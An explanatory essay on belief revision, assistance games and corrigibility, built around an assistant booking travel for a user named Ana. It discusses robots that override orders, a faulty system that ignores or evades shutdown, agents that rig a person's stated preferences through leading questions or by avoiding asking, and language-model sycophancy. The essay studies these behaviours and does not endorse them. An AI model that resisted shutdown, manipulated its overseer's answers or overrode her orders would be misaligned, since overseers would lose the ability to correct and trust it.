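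The order in which claims arrive can also affect the result. Suppose Ana says in separate messages that she ranks the flight above the train and the flight above the bus, and the assistant sets its probability for each claim to 0.9 as it arrives. The second update also raises the probability of the first claim, since both put the flight higher. The first claim ends up at about 0.95 or 0.96 and the second at 0.9. Multiplying odds instead gives the same result in either order.

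The same contrast exists among rules that update ranks. Spohn's conditionalization moves a claim to a chosen firmness, and Schwind and colleagues point out that applying it twice with the same target has the same effect as applying it once, whereas their +x shifts accumulate.

Repeated remarks should not always add up, though. The philosopher Daniel Garber objected that, under Field's rule, someone who keeps glancing at the same cloth in the same dim light would become almost certain of its colour, despite learning nothing new after the first glance. If Ana's phone sends one message three times because of a poor connection, it counts as three corrections under an odds factor, whereas under a Jeffrey shift the copies rightly have no effect. But if she makes the same correction on three separate days, the second and third also have no effect under a Jeffrey shift, which is a mistake. An assistant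 using an odds factor therefore has to judge whether a repeated remark is new evidence, and reduce the factor towards 1 if it is not.

Rules that fix a claim's new probability can satisfy the success postulate. If the assistant believes every claim with a probability of at least 0.75, setting the probability of Ana's latest remark to 0.9 guarantees that the assistant believes it. Her latest remark then overrides any earlier one it contradicts, as it does under AGM.

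A rule that multiplies the odds of a claim by a fixed factor satisfies success only when the assistant's prior for the claim is high enough. With a factor of three and a threshold of 0.75, the assistant believes a claim after one remark only if the claim's prior probability was at least 0.5. No finite factor is large enough for every prior, because a low enough prior always leaves the result below the threshold. If F ≻ T starts at 0.135, it takes three corrections to pass 0.75 and four to pass 0.9.

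Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, compares several rules for changing ranks and shows what it takes to guarantee success. One rule adds 1 to the rank of every hypothesis that contradicts the input, which leaves Ana's assistant still believing TBF after a single remark. Camargo's proposal, which the study recommends as the best expression of AGM's intuitions, instead raises those hypotheses by one more than the highest rank of any hypothesis that fits the input. For F ≻ T that means adding 4, which moves all three flight orders ahead of the others, as lexicographic revision does. The size of the shift comes from the assistant's own ranks and not from anything about the remark. It grows with the rank of the least plausible hypothesis that fits what Ana said.

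Camargo regards AGM as a theory of rational revision, on which a real agent who violates a postulate is irrational. That defence works if the agent has already established that the input deserves belief, but it does not explain why a remark from someone who is wrong one time in four should always override whatever the assistant has learned.

### Feedback that the learner never fully trusts

Jeffrey concluded that an agent need not be certain of any of its evidence, a position he called radical probabilism. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this position suits the training of AI systems. A conventional Bayesian learner updates on propositions that its model already contains, so a teacher has to express every correction as an observation with known likelihoods. Demski would let the teacher directly supply a likelihood ratio for any proposition. Judea Pearl calls such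 an input virtual evidence, and it has the same effect as an odds factor. The teacher could then give feedback on abstract questions, such as how to reason about a problem or how to interpret other feedback, and feedback at every level would remain open to correction.

Suppose Ana's assistant thinks there is an even chance that she is joking when she talks about flying, and that a joking remark is as likely to favour the train as the flight. When she says she would rather fly, the assistant now multiplies the odds of F ≻ T by only 5/3, which raises its probability from 0.135 to 0.206. She then adds, "I wasn't joking", and the assistant triples the odds that she was serious. This raises the probability of F ≻ T to 0.255, although the second message is not about travel. The second message is also open to doubt, and a third could weaken it.

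Demski's other reason concerns hypotheses that a model omits. A Bayesian learner that conditions on reports has to represent the ways a report can go wrong, such as typing mistakes, faulty forms, jokes and impostors. Its usual guarantees also depend on the true hypothesis being among those it considers. A teacher who supplies a ratio can account for a failure that the learner does not represent, as long as the teacher knows about it.

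One objection is that the learner still has to accept something. When a message arrives that carries a factor of three for F ≻ T, the assistant does not doubt that the message arrived or that the factor is three. Conditioning strictly on the event "a message with factor three arrived" would give the same probabilities. Demski grants that this translation is always possible, but replies that Bayes' rule then merely describes an update that something else has already chosen, since the ratio does not come from the learner's model.

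Both points seem right, and together they show where the success postulate still applies. The assistant accepts that it received a message with a certain weight, and it can doubt everything the message says. This commits it to much less than accepting F ≻ T would, because one contrary remark can undo a mistaken factor of three. But most of the risk now comes from the weight. If the sender can choose a message's factor, an impostor needs only one message with a factor of a million. Letting Ana correct the factors through further feedback does not remove the problem, because that feedback needs a factor too. At some point the designer has to choose a number, or a limit on it, that no message can change.

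### Belief as probability above a threshold

Graded rules change how confident the assistant is, while AGM's postulates concern what it believes. The simplest way to connect the two is what the philosopher Richard Foley called the Lockean thesis, that it is rational to believe a claim when its probability reaches some threshold λ greater than one half. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) examines how revision works for an agent that forms beliefs this way.

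Their rule is a cautious Jeffrey shift. If the input's probability is below the threshold λ, the agent raises it to exactly λ, adopting the distribution closest to its old one by Kullback–Leibler divergence among all those that give the input probability λ. If the input's probability is already at or above λ, nothing changes, so hearing a remark again can never lower confidence in it. They then test the rule against the six basic AGM postulates, using preservation in place of vacuity.

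| Postulate | Does the rule always satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Closure | No |
| Success | Yes |
| Inclusion | Yes |
| Preservation | No |
| Consistency | No |
| Extensionality | Yes |

The rule satisfies the success postulate because it sets the resulting confidence at the threshold. Using the odds factor instead would violate the postulate, as the corrections above show. All three failures can occur in Ana's case, starting from the weights 27, 9, 9, 3, 3 and 1.

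- **Closure.** With a threshold of 0.85, the assistant at first believes only that Ana prefers the train to the flight and what follows from it. She says she would rather fly, and F ≻ T rises to 0.85. The claim that her order is not FBT has probability 0.88, so the assistant believes that too. The two claims together imply that the bus is first or last, which has probability 0.79, and the assistant does not believe it.
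- **Preservation.** With the same threshold and the same starting beliefs, Ana says that she prefers the bus to the train. This is compatible with T ≻ F, so AGM requires the assistant to keep T ≻ F and conclude BTF. Under the threshold rule, the probability of T ≻ F falls from 0.87 to 0.73, and the assistant gives it up.
- **Consistency.** With a threshold of 0.6, her remark that she would rather fly brings F ≻ T to 0.6. But BFT, FTB and FBT, the only orders that make it true, each have a probability below 0.4. The assistant therefore believes that she prefers the flight and also believes, of each order in which she does, that it is not hers.

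The failure of preservation seems to count in the rule's favour. The less Ana likes the train, the more likely she is to rank it below the flight, so a remark can be evidence against a belief without contradicting it. Lin's weaker system of belief revision also allows this. The loss of consistency is harder to defend if other parts of the system reason from the list of beliefs, though it does less damage than it would under AGM. The belief set is not closed under logical consequence, so the assistant does not end up believing everything. It can also still choose bookings from the probabilities.

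Flaminio and colleagues also show that, apart from trivial cases, a threshold can give a closed set of beliefs only if the probabilities contain what they call a step, a hypothesis that is more probable than all the less probable ones put together. Ana's starting weights have three steps, because 27 is more than 9 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 1, 9 is more than 3 + 3 + 1, and 3 is more than 1. These correspond to the three inner spheres in Grove's construction. With a threshold of 0.51, the assistant believes that her order is TBF. With 0.85 it believes only what TBF, BTF and TFB have in common, and with 0.95 only that her order is not FBT. A threshold of 0.75 falls between the steps, and the beliefs are not closed.

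Feedback can remove the steps. After two corrections under the odds factor, three of the orders have weight 27 and the other three have weight 9. Because 27 does not exceed the combined weight of the three lighter orders, no threshold short of certainty gives the assistant a closed set of beliefs with any content. Three corrections restore two of the steps. A designer who picks a threshold in advance can therefore expect the assistant to lose closure at some point, most likely when the evidence is evenly balanced.

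The requirement also becomes harder to meet as the number of open hypotheses grows. Flaminio and colleagues show that if the assistant's closed beliefs leave n hypotheses open, the claim that one of them is true must have a probability above n/(n + 1). For two orders of travel, that threshold is about 0.67. For a learner that still considers a thousand goals possible, it is above 0.999, so the learner would have to be almost certain that the true goal is among them before it could hold any beliefs in AGM's sense.

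## Obeying the latest order or acting on inferred preferences

Even a learner that is too uncertain to hold beliefs in AGM's sense must choose how to act when it receives an order. The success postulate constrains what Ana's assistant believes after she says "Book the flight", whereas obedience concerns what it does. Research on assistance games mostly studies the assistant's actions, but it is relevant to the success postulate because blind obedience, like success, lets what the person says override the assistant's own judgment.

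### An obedient robot and an inferring robot

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from the same person. The person and the robot share a reward that only the person knows. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Each action has features φ, such as price and journey time, and the weights θ represent how much she cares about each feature. The action's reward is θ · φ, the weighted sum of its features. Rounds are independent, so the robot never has to give up reward now to learn something for later.

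The person is noisily rational. She gives better orders more often than worse ones, according to

P(order a) ∝ exp(reward of a / β)

As β approaches 0, Ana almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders become closer to random. If β is 1 and her choices score 2, 1 and 0 as before, she orders her favourite 67 per cent of the time, her second choice 24 per cent and her last choice 9 per cent.

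The obedient robot carries out the human's latest order. The inferring robot estimates the human's preferences, θ, from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues measure the inferring robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the latest order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the expected extra reward from acting on its estimate instead of following that order. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

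By Theorem 1, the best possible robot is an inferring robot that uses the average θ under its current probabilities. Because the reward is linear in θ, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average θ, so the robot can score every action this way and take the best. The action she ordered is among those it scores, so in expectation it never does worse than the obedient robot.

By Theorem 3, this best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she is, each order is the best action under every θ that fits her orders so far, and so under their average too. If she sometimes errs and the robot's prior gave her true θ some weight, the robot's estimate converges on that θ and the robot eventually declines her bad orders. Similarly, Boutilier and colleagues show that an agent is guaranteed to believe every report immediately only if false reports are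 impossible.

Some robots ignore any prior and use the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. In Theorem 4, Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows the first order whenever at least one θ would make that order the best action. Multiplying such a θ by a large constant makes the order almost certain, so the estimate favours values of this kind. Milli and colleagues cap the size of θ because the likelihood would otherwise keep rising without reaching a maximum. If this robot refuses a first order, so does every other robot that acts on inferred preferences. A robot with a prior may refuse a first order that this one follows, because the prior can outweigh a single order.

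Suppose Ana's assistant starts with the last section's weights, from 27 for TBF down to 1 for FBT, and β is 1. She orders a flight. The assistant now expects a score of 1.37 from the train and 0.93 from the flight, so it books the train against her order. If she orders a flight again, the expected scores become 1.53 for the flight and 1.05 for the train, and it obeys. A maximum likelihood assistant would have booked the flight the first time, since FTB and FBT make her order most probable. But it gives later orders no more weight than earlier ones. If she orders a flight and then a train, FTB and TFB explain the two orders equally well, so the estimate doesn't favor the train. A rule that satisfies success would favor it, because she ordered it last.

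### A robot with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues simulated the maximum likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and β set to 2, drawing θ and the features from normal distributions. At that β, Ana would order her favourite only about half the time. The robot did better than an obedient one and approached the largest possible advantage, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. A less rational person's orders were weaker evidence about θ, so the robot's advantage took longer to appear, but it was eventually larger.

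"Should Robots be Obedient?" also tests a robot that has the wrong list of features. The robot was more obedient with irrelevant features added than with the correct list, and it still reached the full advantage. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative, so the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

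Suppose Ana orders the train whenever she has heavy luggage, but the assistant doesn't represent luggage. Her orders look like mistakes to the assistant, so it corrects them. An assistant that also tracks the weather has more possible explanations for an order, so it dismisses fewer orders.

The robot can sometimes detect the problem. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders and check whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led to the same action. By Theorem 4, this should nearly always happen if the features are right, so if it happens too rarely, the robot keeps obeying for good. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

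A wrong β matters less for the maximum likelihood robot. Only the ratio θ/β affects how probable the orders are, so a wrong β rescales the robot's estimate of θ without changing which action comes out best. The robot with a prior does better when its model is correct, but it is more fragile because it needs the right β to weigh the orders against the prior.

### What later assistance games have added

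These 2017 results come from proofs and from simulations of people who follow the noise formula exactly. The simulated people never change their minds or consider how the robot will interpret their orders. Later work relaxes several of these assumptions.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person anticipates the robot's response. She and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that interprets her move as if she were working alone sees a block at the side as the only good move for A and as one of two good moves for B. If b is its initial probability for A, seeing her place a block at the side raises this to at most

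2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot puts its own block on top. If she wants A and places her block on top instead, that block is already wrong and the robot completes B, so at that point she cannot get shape A whatever she does.

Their alternative is a robot that assumes she knows how it will respond. If she wanted B, she could show it by placing her block on top without losing anything, so a block at the side must mean A. As her assumed rationality increases, the robot's belief in A approaches certainty from any starting probability above 0. The robot then roughly satisfies the success postulate, since it accepts what her move conveys whatever it believed before, but it does so by interpreting the move.

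The method needs a separate free signal for each goal, and it gives accidental moves the same weight as deliberate ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the person. They reply that the robot is in any case more responsive to what the person does. This is a good reply when the robot starts out wrong, but a weaker one when the person makes a mistake.

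*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the assistant infer both a person's tastes and her degree of rationality from her choices. Learning both is more realistic, but it can weaken the effect of her corrections. Suppose Ana's assistant is 90 per cent sure that she prefers the train to the flight and knows that she misstates one answer in ten. Two answers of "flight" make it 90 per cent sure that she prefers the flight. Now suppose the assistant also starts with a 50 per cent chance that she answers at random. The first "flight" raises that chance to 74 per cent, because the assistant expected "train" and a random answer is more likely to be "flight" than a careful one. After the second, the assistant is still only 31 per cent sure that she prefers the flight.

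When there are several assistants, one of them may, oddly, defer more as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two agents that can each act or let a human choose for them. They find this pattern in some cases where the agents are unsure whether their best actions depend on each other. These are calculated equilibria, so they show that the pattern is possible but not how common it is.

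### When the learner has nothing left to learn

A value learner has a reason to accept correction even without a rule requiring obedience. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the robot is uncertain about her preferences and she knows them, letting her decide is worth more than either alternative, because she blocks the action exactly when it would be bad for her.

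Suppose a non-refundable flight is worth 10 to Ana if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she does. Booking without asking has an expected value of 2. Letting her decide is worth 6 if she never makes a mistake and 3.5 if she misstates one answer in four. With the same error rate but 90 per cent confidence, booking is worth 8 and letting her decide is worth 6.5. The assistant stops deferring once its confidence exceeds 75 per cent, the rate at which she answers correctly. If it asked anyway and she refused the flight, its confidence would fall from 90 to 75 per cent, and it would still expect to gain by booking.

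This is reasonable if the assistant's probabilities are right. In the objection known as fully updated deference, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a learner defers only while the person can still tell it something useful. Once it has learned that, it pursues whatever it infers she wants, even if all its hypotheses are wrong.

Suppose Ana would rather not travel at all, but the six hypotheses only rank ways of travelling. She tells the assistant to stop booking, but it asks how she would travel if she had to, and she truthfully answers that she would go by train. The assistant has now learned everything it can within its hypotheses, and it books a train.

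*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They disagree about whether an AI should obey the latest order or act on the preferences it has inferred.

Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether a learner would let itself be switched off while it is still uncertain about a person's preferences. Yudkowsky says it would do better to refuse, keep gathering information and then act. Russell answers that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the person might have reasons to stop, so the learner should defer unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

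The second question is how certain the learner must be before it stops deferring. Russell thinks it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky replies that certainty isn't needed, because the learner stops asking once the downsides of gathering more evidence outweigh the benefits, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance.

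The third is how bad a wrong prior would be. Russell suggests that a learner whose closest hypothesis misses the truth by 0.1 per cent could still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up very far from what they value.

According to the post, the crux is whether the learner can end up with a wrong model that correction can't fix. No one has measured this for an advanced system, but smaller cases show that it can happen. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example caused by a single wrong sign. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about her preferences that is equally likely to go either way. One time in ten, a programming error makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.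 The risky action then looks better to the system whichever way the fact turns out, so no order can change its choice. The person therefore loses 50 one time in twenty, which lowers her expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, her expected value is negative however she plays.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. Carey explains that Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes the robot's probabilities over θ are correct. The two results are compatible but describe different situations, and a person usually wants a shutdown command for the one in which something in the system is wrong.

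### Feedback that no hypothesis predicts

One reply to the objection is that a learner with a wrong model should notice. If Ana keeps saying things that are improbable under every hypothesis, the most likely explanation is eventually that the right hypothesis is missing. The check by Milli and colleagues works on this principle. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every goal.

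The assistant can apply the idea by keeping some probability for "none of the six orders". Suppose it gives this option 5 per cent, spreads the rest evenly over the six orders, and expects Ana to slip in one answer in ten. Under "none", it treats every answer as a coin toss. It asks the three comparisons in rotation, and she gives the same circular answers each time. Under the best-fitting orders, she must have slipped once in every round, so each round has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, compared with 0.125 for three coin tosses. After six rounds, the assistant gives "none" a probability of 59 per cent.

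However, the result depends on how many slips the assistant expects. If it expects one answer in four to be wrong, a round with one slip has a probability of 0.14, which is higher than 0.125. Its suspicion peaks at 7 per cent and then fades, although Ana's answers never vary. A learner that expects a lot of noise can dismiss as error the evidence that should make it suspicious. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that modify themselves. Such an agent might remove a concept like consent from its hypotheses because it seemed irrelevant to its reward, and would then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical failure, not one observed in deployed systems. The agent would narrow its own hypotheses by accident, whereas a fixed credible set is chosen by a designer.

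Some errors produce no surprises. When Ana would rather stay at home, her answers about trains, buses and flights still fit one of the six orders perfectly. Carey makes the same criticism of the check by Milli and colleagues. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. During the trial period, the person repeatedly orders this one action, and the system predicts her orders perfectly. The check finds nothing wrong, but after the trial the system performs the bad version every time. If the good version was shutting down, the system ignores every later shutdown order.

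Surprise therefore helps the assistant detect some missing hypotheses. The assistant can't tell from surprise alone which hypothesis is missing, since a faulty form or an impostor could produce the same answers. It also needs a policy for what to do once it is suspicious. For bookings, it seems sensible to obey until a person has investigated, provided that Ana is giving the orders.

### Gaining from what the person says

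If an assistant always obeys the latest order, it may also have a reason to influence that order. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that an agent that updates its values on new information in effect selects its future values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out the consequences for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

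Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers. Being uninfluenceable is a stronger requirement than being unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it discover them.

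The success postulate makes this kind of rigging easy when the assistant takes Ana's words as fact. Suppose the assistant's probability for F ≻ T is 0.135, as before. Ana answers a neutral question correctly three times in four. If the assistant instead asks "Shall I just get you the quick flight?", she says yes 95 per cent of the time if she prefers flying and 80 per cent of the time if she doesn't. An assistant that believes whatever she says last has a 32 per cent chance of coming to believe F ≻ T after the neutral question and an 82 per cent chance after the leading one.

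A Bayesian assistant that knows how the wording affects her can't manipulate its beliefs in this way. After the leading question, a yes raises its probability only to 0.156, and a no lowers it to 0.037. The average over her two answers is still 0.135, the same as for the neutral question. This holds only if the assistant's model of her reactions is accurate.

The assistant also needs a motive for rigging, and it has one if it scores its bookings by the preference it will attribute to Ana at the end. If flights are easier to find than trains, it then scores higher when she says she prefers flying. If it instead judged each booking by its current best estimate of what she wants, it would gain nothing by changing what she says.

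Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid with a mother, a father, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared these ordinary agents with a second kind, for which the correct career was the one the mother would name if the agent followed a default route to her. When it was known that the mother would say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked to her and back before collecting the money, because it counted the money at full value only after hearing her answer. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, scoring 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the doctor's reward. An assistant has the same reason not to ask Ana what she prefers if it expects her to say "train" but scores better while it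 believes she prefers flying.

Keeping the averages fixed does not prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it will want its opponent to win. Each side still has an even chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning.

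The second kind of agent in the grid avoids these problems because its goal depends only on what would have happened under the default route. Ana's assistant could likewise aim to satisfy the preferences she would have stated if nobody had switched it on. Nothing it says to her can change those. However, it would have no reason to follow a preference she developed afterwards, and it would have to infer what she would have said in a situation that never occurred. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". The ability to correct the assistant at any time is therefore in tension with immunity to its influence.

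*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures the joint success of a person and their assistant by regret, meaning how far their results fall short of a benchmark. Unlike the 2017 model, it allows the person's preferences to change from one round to the next. But the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so the assistant's behaviour can't change what the person will want. For example, the model can represent Ana developing a fear of flying, but not Ana getting used to flights because her assistant kept booking them.

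### Which rule answers which worry

Requiring the assistant to believe Ana's latest remark and requiring it to carry out her latest order have different effects on these problems.

| Worry | Must believe the latest remark | Must carry out the latest order |
|---|---|---|
| Ana misstates what she wants | It believes the mistake. | It books the mistake. |
| The assistant is confident and wrong, but her real order is on its list | Her remark overrides its old belief. | Her order decides the booking, whatever it believes. |
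| Her real preference is not on the list | It adopts a wrong hypothesis or a contradiction. | She can stop a booking, but it still chooses badly when she gives no order. |
| The assistant avoids hearing from her | No help, since no remark arrives. | No help, since no order arrives. |
| The assistant influences what she says | It gains more from doing so. | It gains more if its score depends on pleasing her. |

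Obedience protects better when the hypotheses are wrong, because it doesn't rely on them. Carey shows this with a version of the faulty system that always shuts down when told to. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the system ignores her. She gets 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the system works and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can take a route on which no shutdown order can reach it, it does, and she again loses on average. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve this, since a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to disable or avoid it.

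Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the agent's goals instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent has five aims, in order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. No gain on the task can compensate for acting without approval. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the agent always waits, whatever it has observed. It therefore defers even when it has nothing left to learn, which answers the objection about fully updated deference. However, the agent also waits when the person is about to make a mistake, so it loses the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues measured.

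The requirement to tell the truth blocks only some kinds of influence. The question "Shall I just get you the quick flight?" isn't false, but it still changes what Ana says. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. Applying this description requires someone to decide which kinds of influence are inappropriate.

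Nayebi also proves that this kind of obedience and benefit to the person are logically independent. An agent can defer perfectly and leave her worse off, or help her while resisting control. Nayebi's guarantee that she doesn't lose on average assumes that shutting down is not harmful in itself, and that she switches the agent off whenever she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutting down. If Ana approves every booking without reading it, the second assumption fails, and a perfectly obedient assistant can keep booking flights she doesn't want.

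## How language models respond to the latest correction

If Ana's assistant were a language model, her feedback could affect it through training or through conversation. Developers train such models on people's comparisons between responses, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a correction affects the model only as part of the text of a conversation. We can calculate whether the training update satisfies the success postulate, but we need experiments to find out whether the model's response to a correction in conversation does.

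### What one comparison does in training

Much preference training uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a reward r, and a person picks option a over option b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the noise formula from the obedience experiments, applied to two options with β = 1. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the simplest version, each recorded choice raises the chosen option's reward by η(1 − P) and lowers the other's by the same amount. P is the probability the formula gave to that choice, and η is the learning rate, a small number the developer sets.

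Suppose the train starts with a reward of 2, the bus with 1 and the flight with 0, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Ana picks the flight over the train, a choice the formula had given a probability of 12 per cent. The update raises the flight's reward to 0.09 and lowers the train's to 1.91, so the probability rises to 14 per cent. The train still has the highest reward, so the assistant would still book it.

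Ana would have to make the same choice fifteen times before the flight overtook the train. The rewards would then be about 1.05 for the flight, 1 for the bus and 0.95 for the train. The assistant's estimate would go directly from TBF to FBT, the order that Grove's rule excluded as the least plausible, because the update changes only the rewards of the two options she compared. In a real language model, a single network computes every reward, so comparing flights with trains would also change the bus's reward, in a direction that is hard to predict.

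If the developer fits all the data together, the order of the choices doesn't matter. Suppose 60 of 100 choices between the train and the flight favour the train. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(60/40), or 0.405. One more choice of the flight lowers it to 0.381, whether it came first or last. If the choices come from many different people, the gap describes an average person, and Ana's correction counts as one more piece of evidence about what people in general like.

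Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It treats a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which the model's probability of producing that response has changed since training began. It then applies the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a single comparison again moves the estimate by a limited amount.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people sometimes choose the worse option, mostly when the two options are close. The formula gives little probability to someone pressing the wrong button when the difference is large. Three common modifications allow for such mistakes. Let Δ be the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, σ(Δ) the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice, and ε the share of labels the developer thinks are wrong. Ordinary training minimises −log σ(Δ).

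- Label smoothing minimises −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ), as if each choice had gone slightly both ways. DPO with this change is known as conservative DPO.
- A noise-corrected loss minimises [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε). If a share ε of the labels really is flipped at random, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels on average. DPO with this change is known as robust DPO.
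- An error rate inside the likelihood gives −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)], which says that the recorded choice is either what the person meant or a slip.

The table shows how much a single choice of the flight changes the reward gap (flight minus train), with ε = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. The last column gives each method's final probability of choosing the flight if 70 per cent of the labels favour the flight.

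| Method | Gap starts at −5 | Gap starts at −2 | Gap starts at +3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.199 | +0.176 | +0.009 | 0.70 |
| Label smoothing | +0.179 | +0.156 | −0.011 | 0.66 |
| Noise-corrected | +0.224 | +0.201 | +0.034 | 0.75 |
| Error rate in the likelihood | +0.010 | +0.086 | +0.008 | 0.75 |

Label smoothing behaves like a small step towards a Jeffrey shift to 0.9, so it too can make the model less sure of a preference that Ana confirms. Although it is designed for noisy labels, the noise-corrected loss makes each label count for more, because it compensates for the way random flips dilute the evidence in the labels.

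Only the method with an error rate in its likelihood discounts a surprising label. The more strongly the model's estimate conflicts with Ana's choice, the more the method treats that choice as a slip, which is a gradual form of the credible set. If the gap starts at −5, Ana would need to repeat her choice about 130 times to reverse the estimate, compared with about 30 times under ordinary training. This protects the model from careless labelling, but it also makes a confident mistake harder to correct.

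None of the four methods satisfies the success postulate. At this learning rate, one step of ordinary training moves the gap by at most 0.2, so a single choice reverses the estimate only if the two options were nearly level. All four satisfy the weaker postulate for improvement operators, because enough repetitions of the same choice will put the flight ahead. A developer could make a method satisfy the success postulate by training repeatedly on the newest comparison until its winner came out ahead, but the next opposite comparison would then undo the result, and earlier data would hardly count.

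### Contradicting a model in conversation

In conversation the change has no such limit, and a model can reverse its answer after one sentence. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model does it merely because the user disagrees.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The claim stayed the same while its source varied between the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work and a lookup tool. Some prompts stated how often the source had been right before.

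The models followed false claims from every kind of source, and did so more often when the source's stated track record was better. An unsupported opinion moved them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a credible source moved them far more than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

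Shapira and colleagues also gave models claims that were correct half the time, on questions the models had first got wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted the claim in 78 per cent of cases when it came from the user and in 98 per cent when it came from a reliable source. For Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent.

The success postulate, applied to the claims themselves, would require a learner to adopt 100 per cent of claims from every source. Sonnet 5 comes close for reliable sources. Opus 5 resembles a learner that treats only a narrow set of claims as credible. Even if every claim it adopted from a reliable source was correct, it still rejected at least 46 per cent of the correct claims. A good learner would adopt claims from reliable sources much more often than claims from unreliable ones, and this gap is 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5.

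A model can be right to adopt a claim that turns out to be false. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the claimed answer 0.1. If the source is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, it is nine times as likely to make this claim when the claim is true as when the model's own answer is correct. Bayes' rule then puts the claimed answer at 0.5 and the model's own at 0.44, so the model should switch. Real sources tend to make plausible mistakes, which weakens the case for switching, but Shapira and colleagues are right that one should judge an update by the evidence available at the time and not by whether the new answer is correct.

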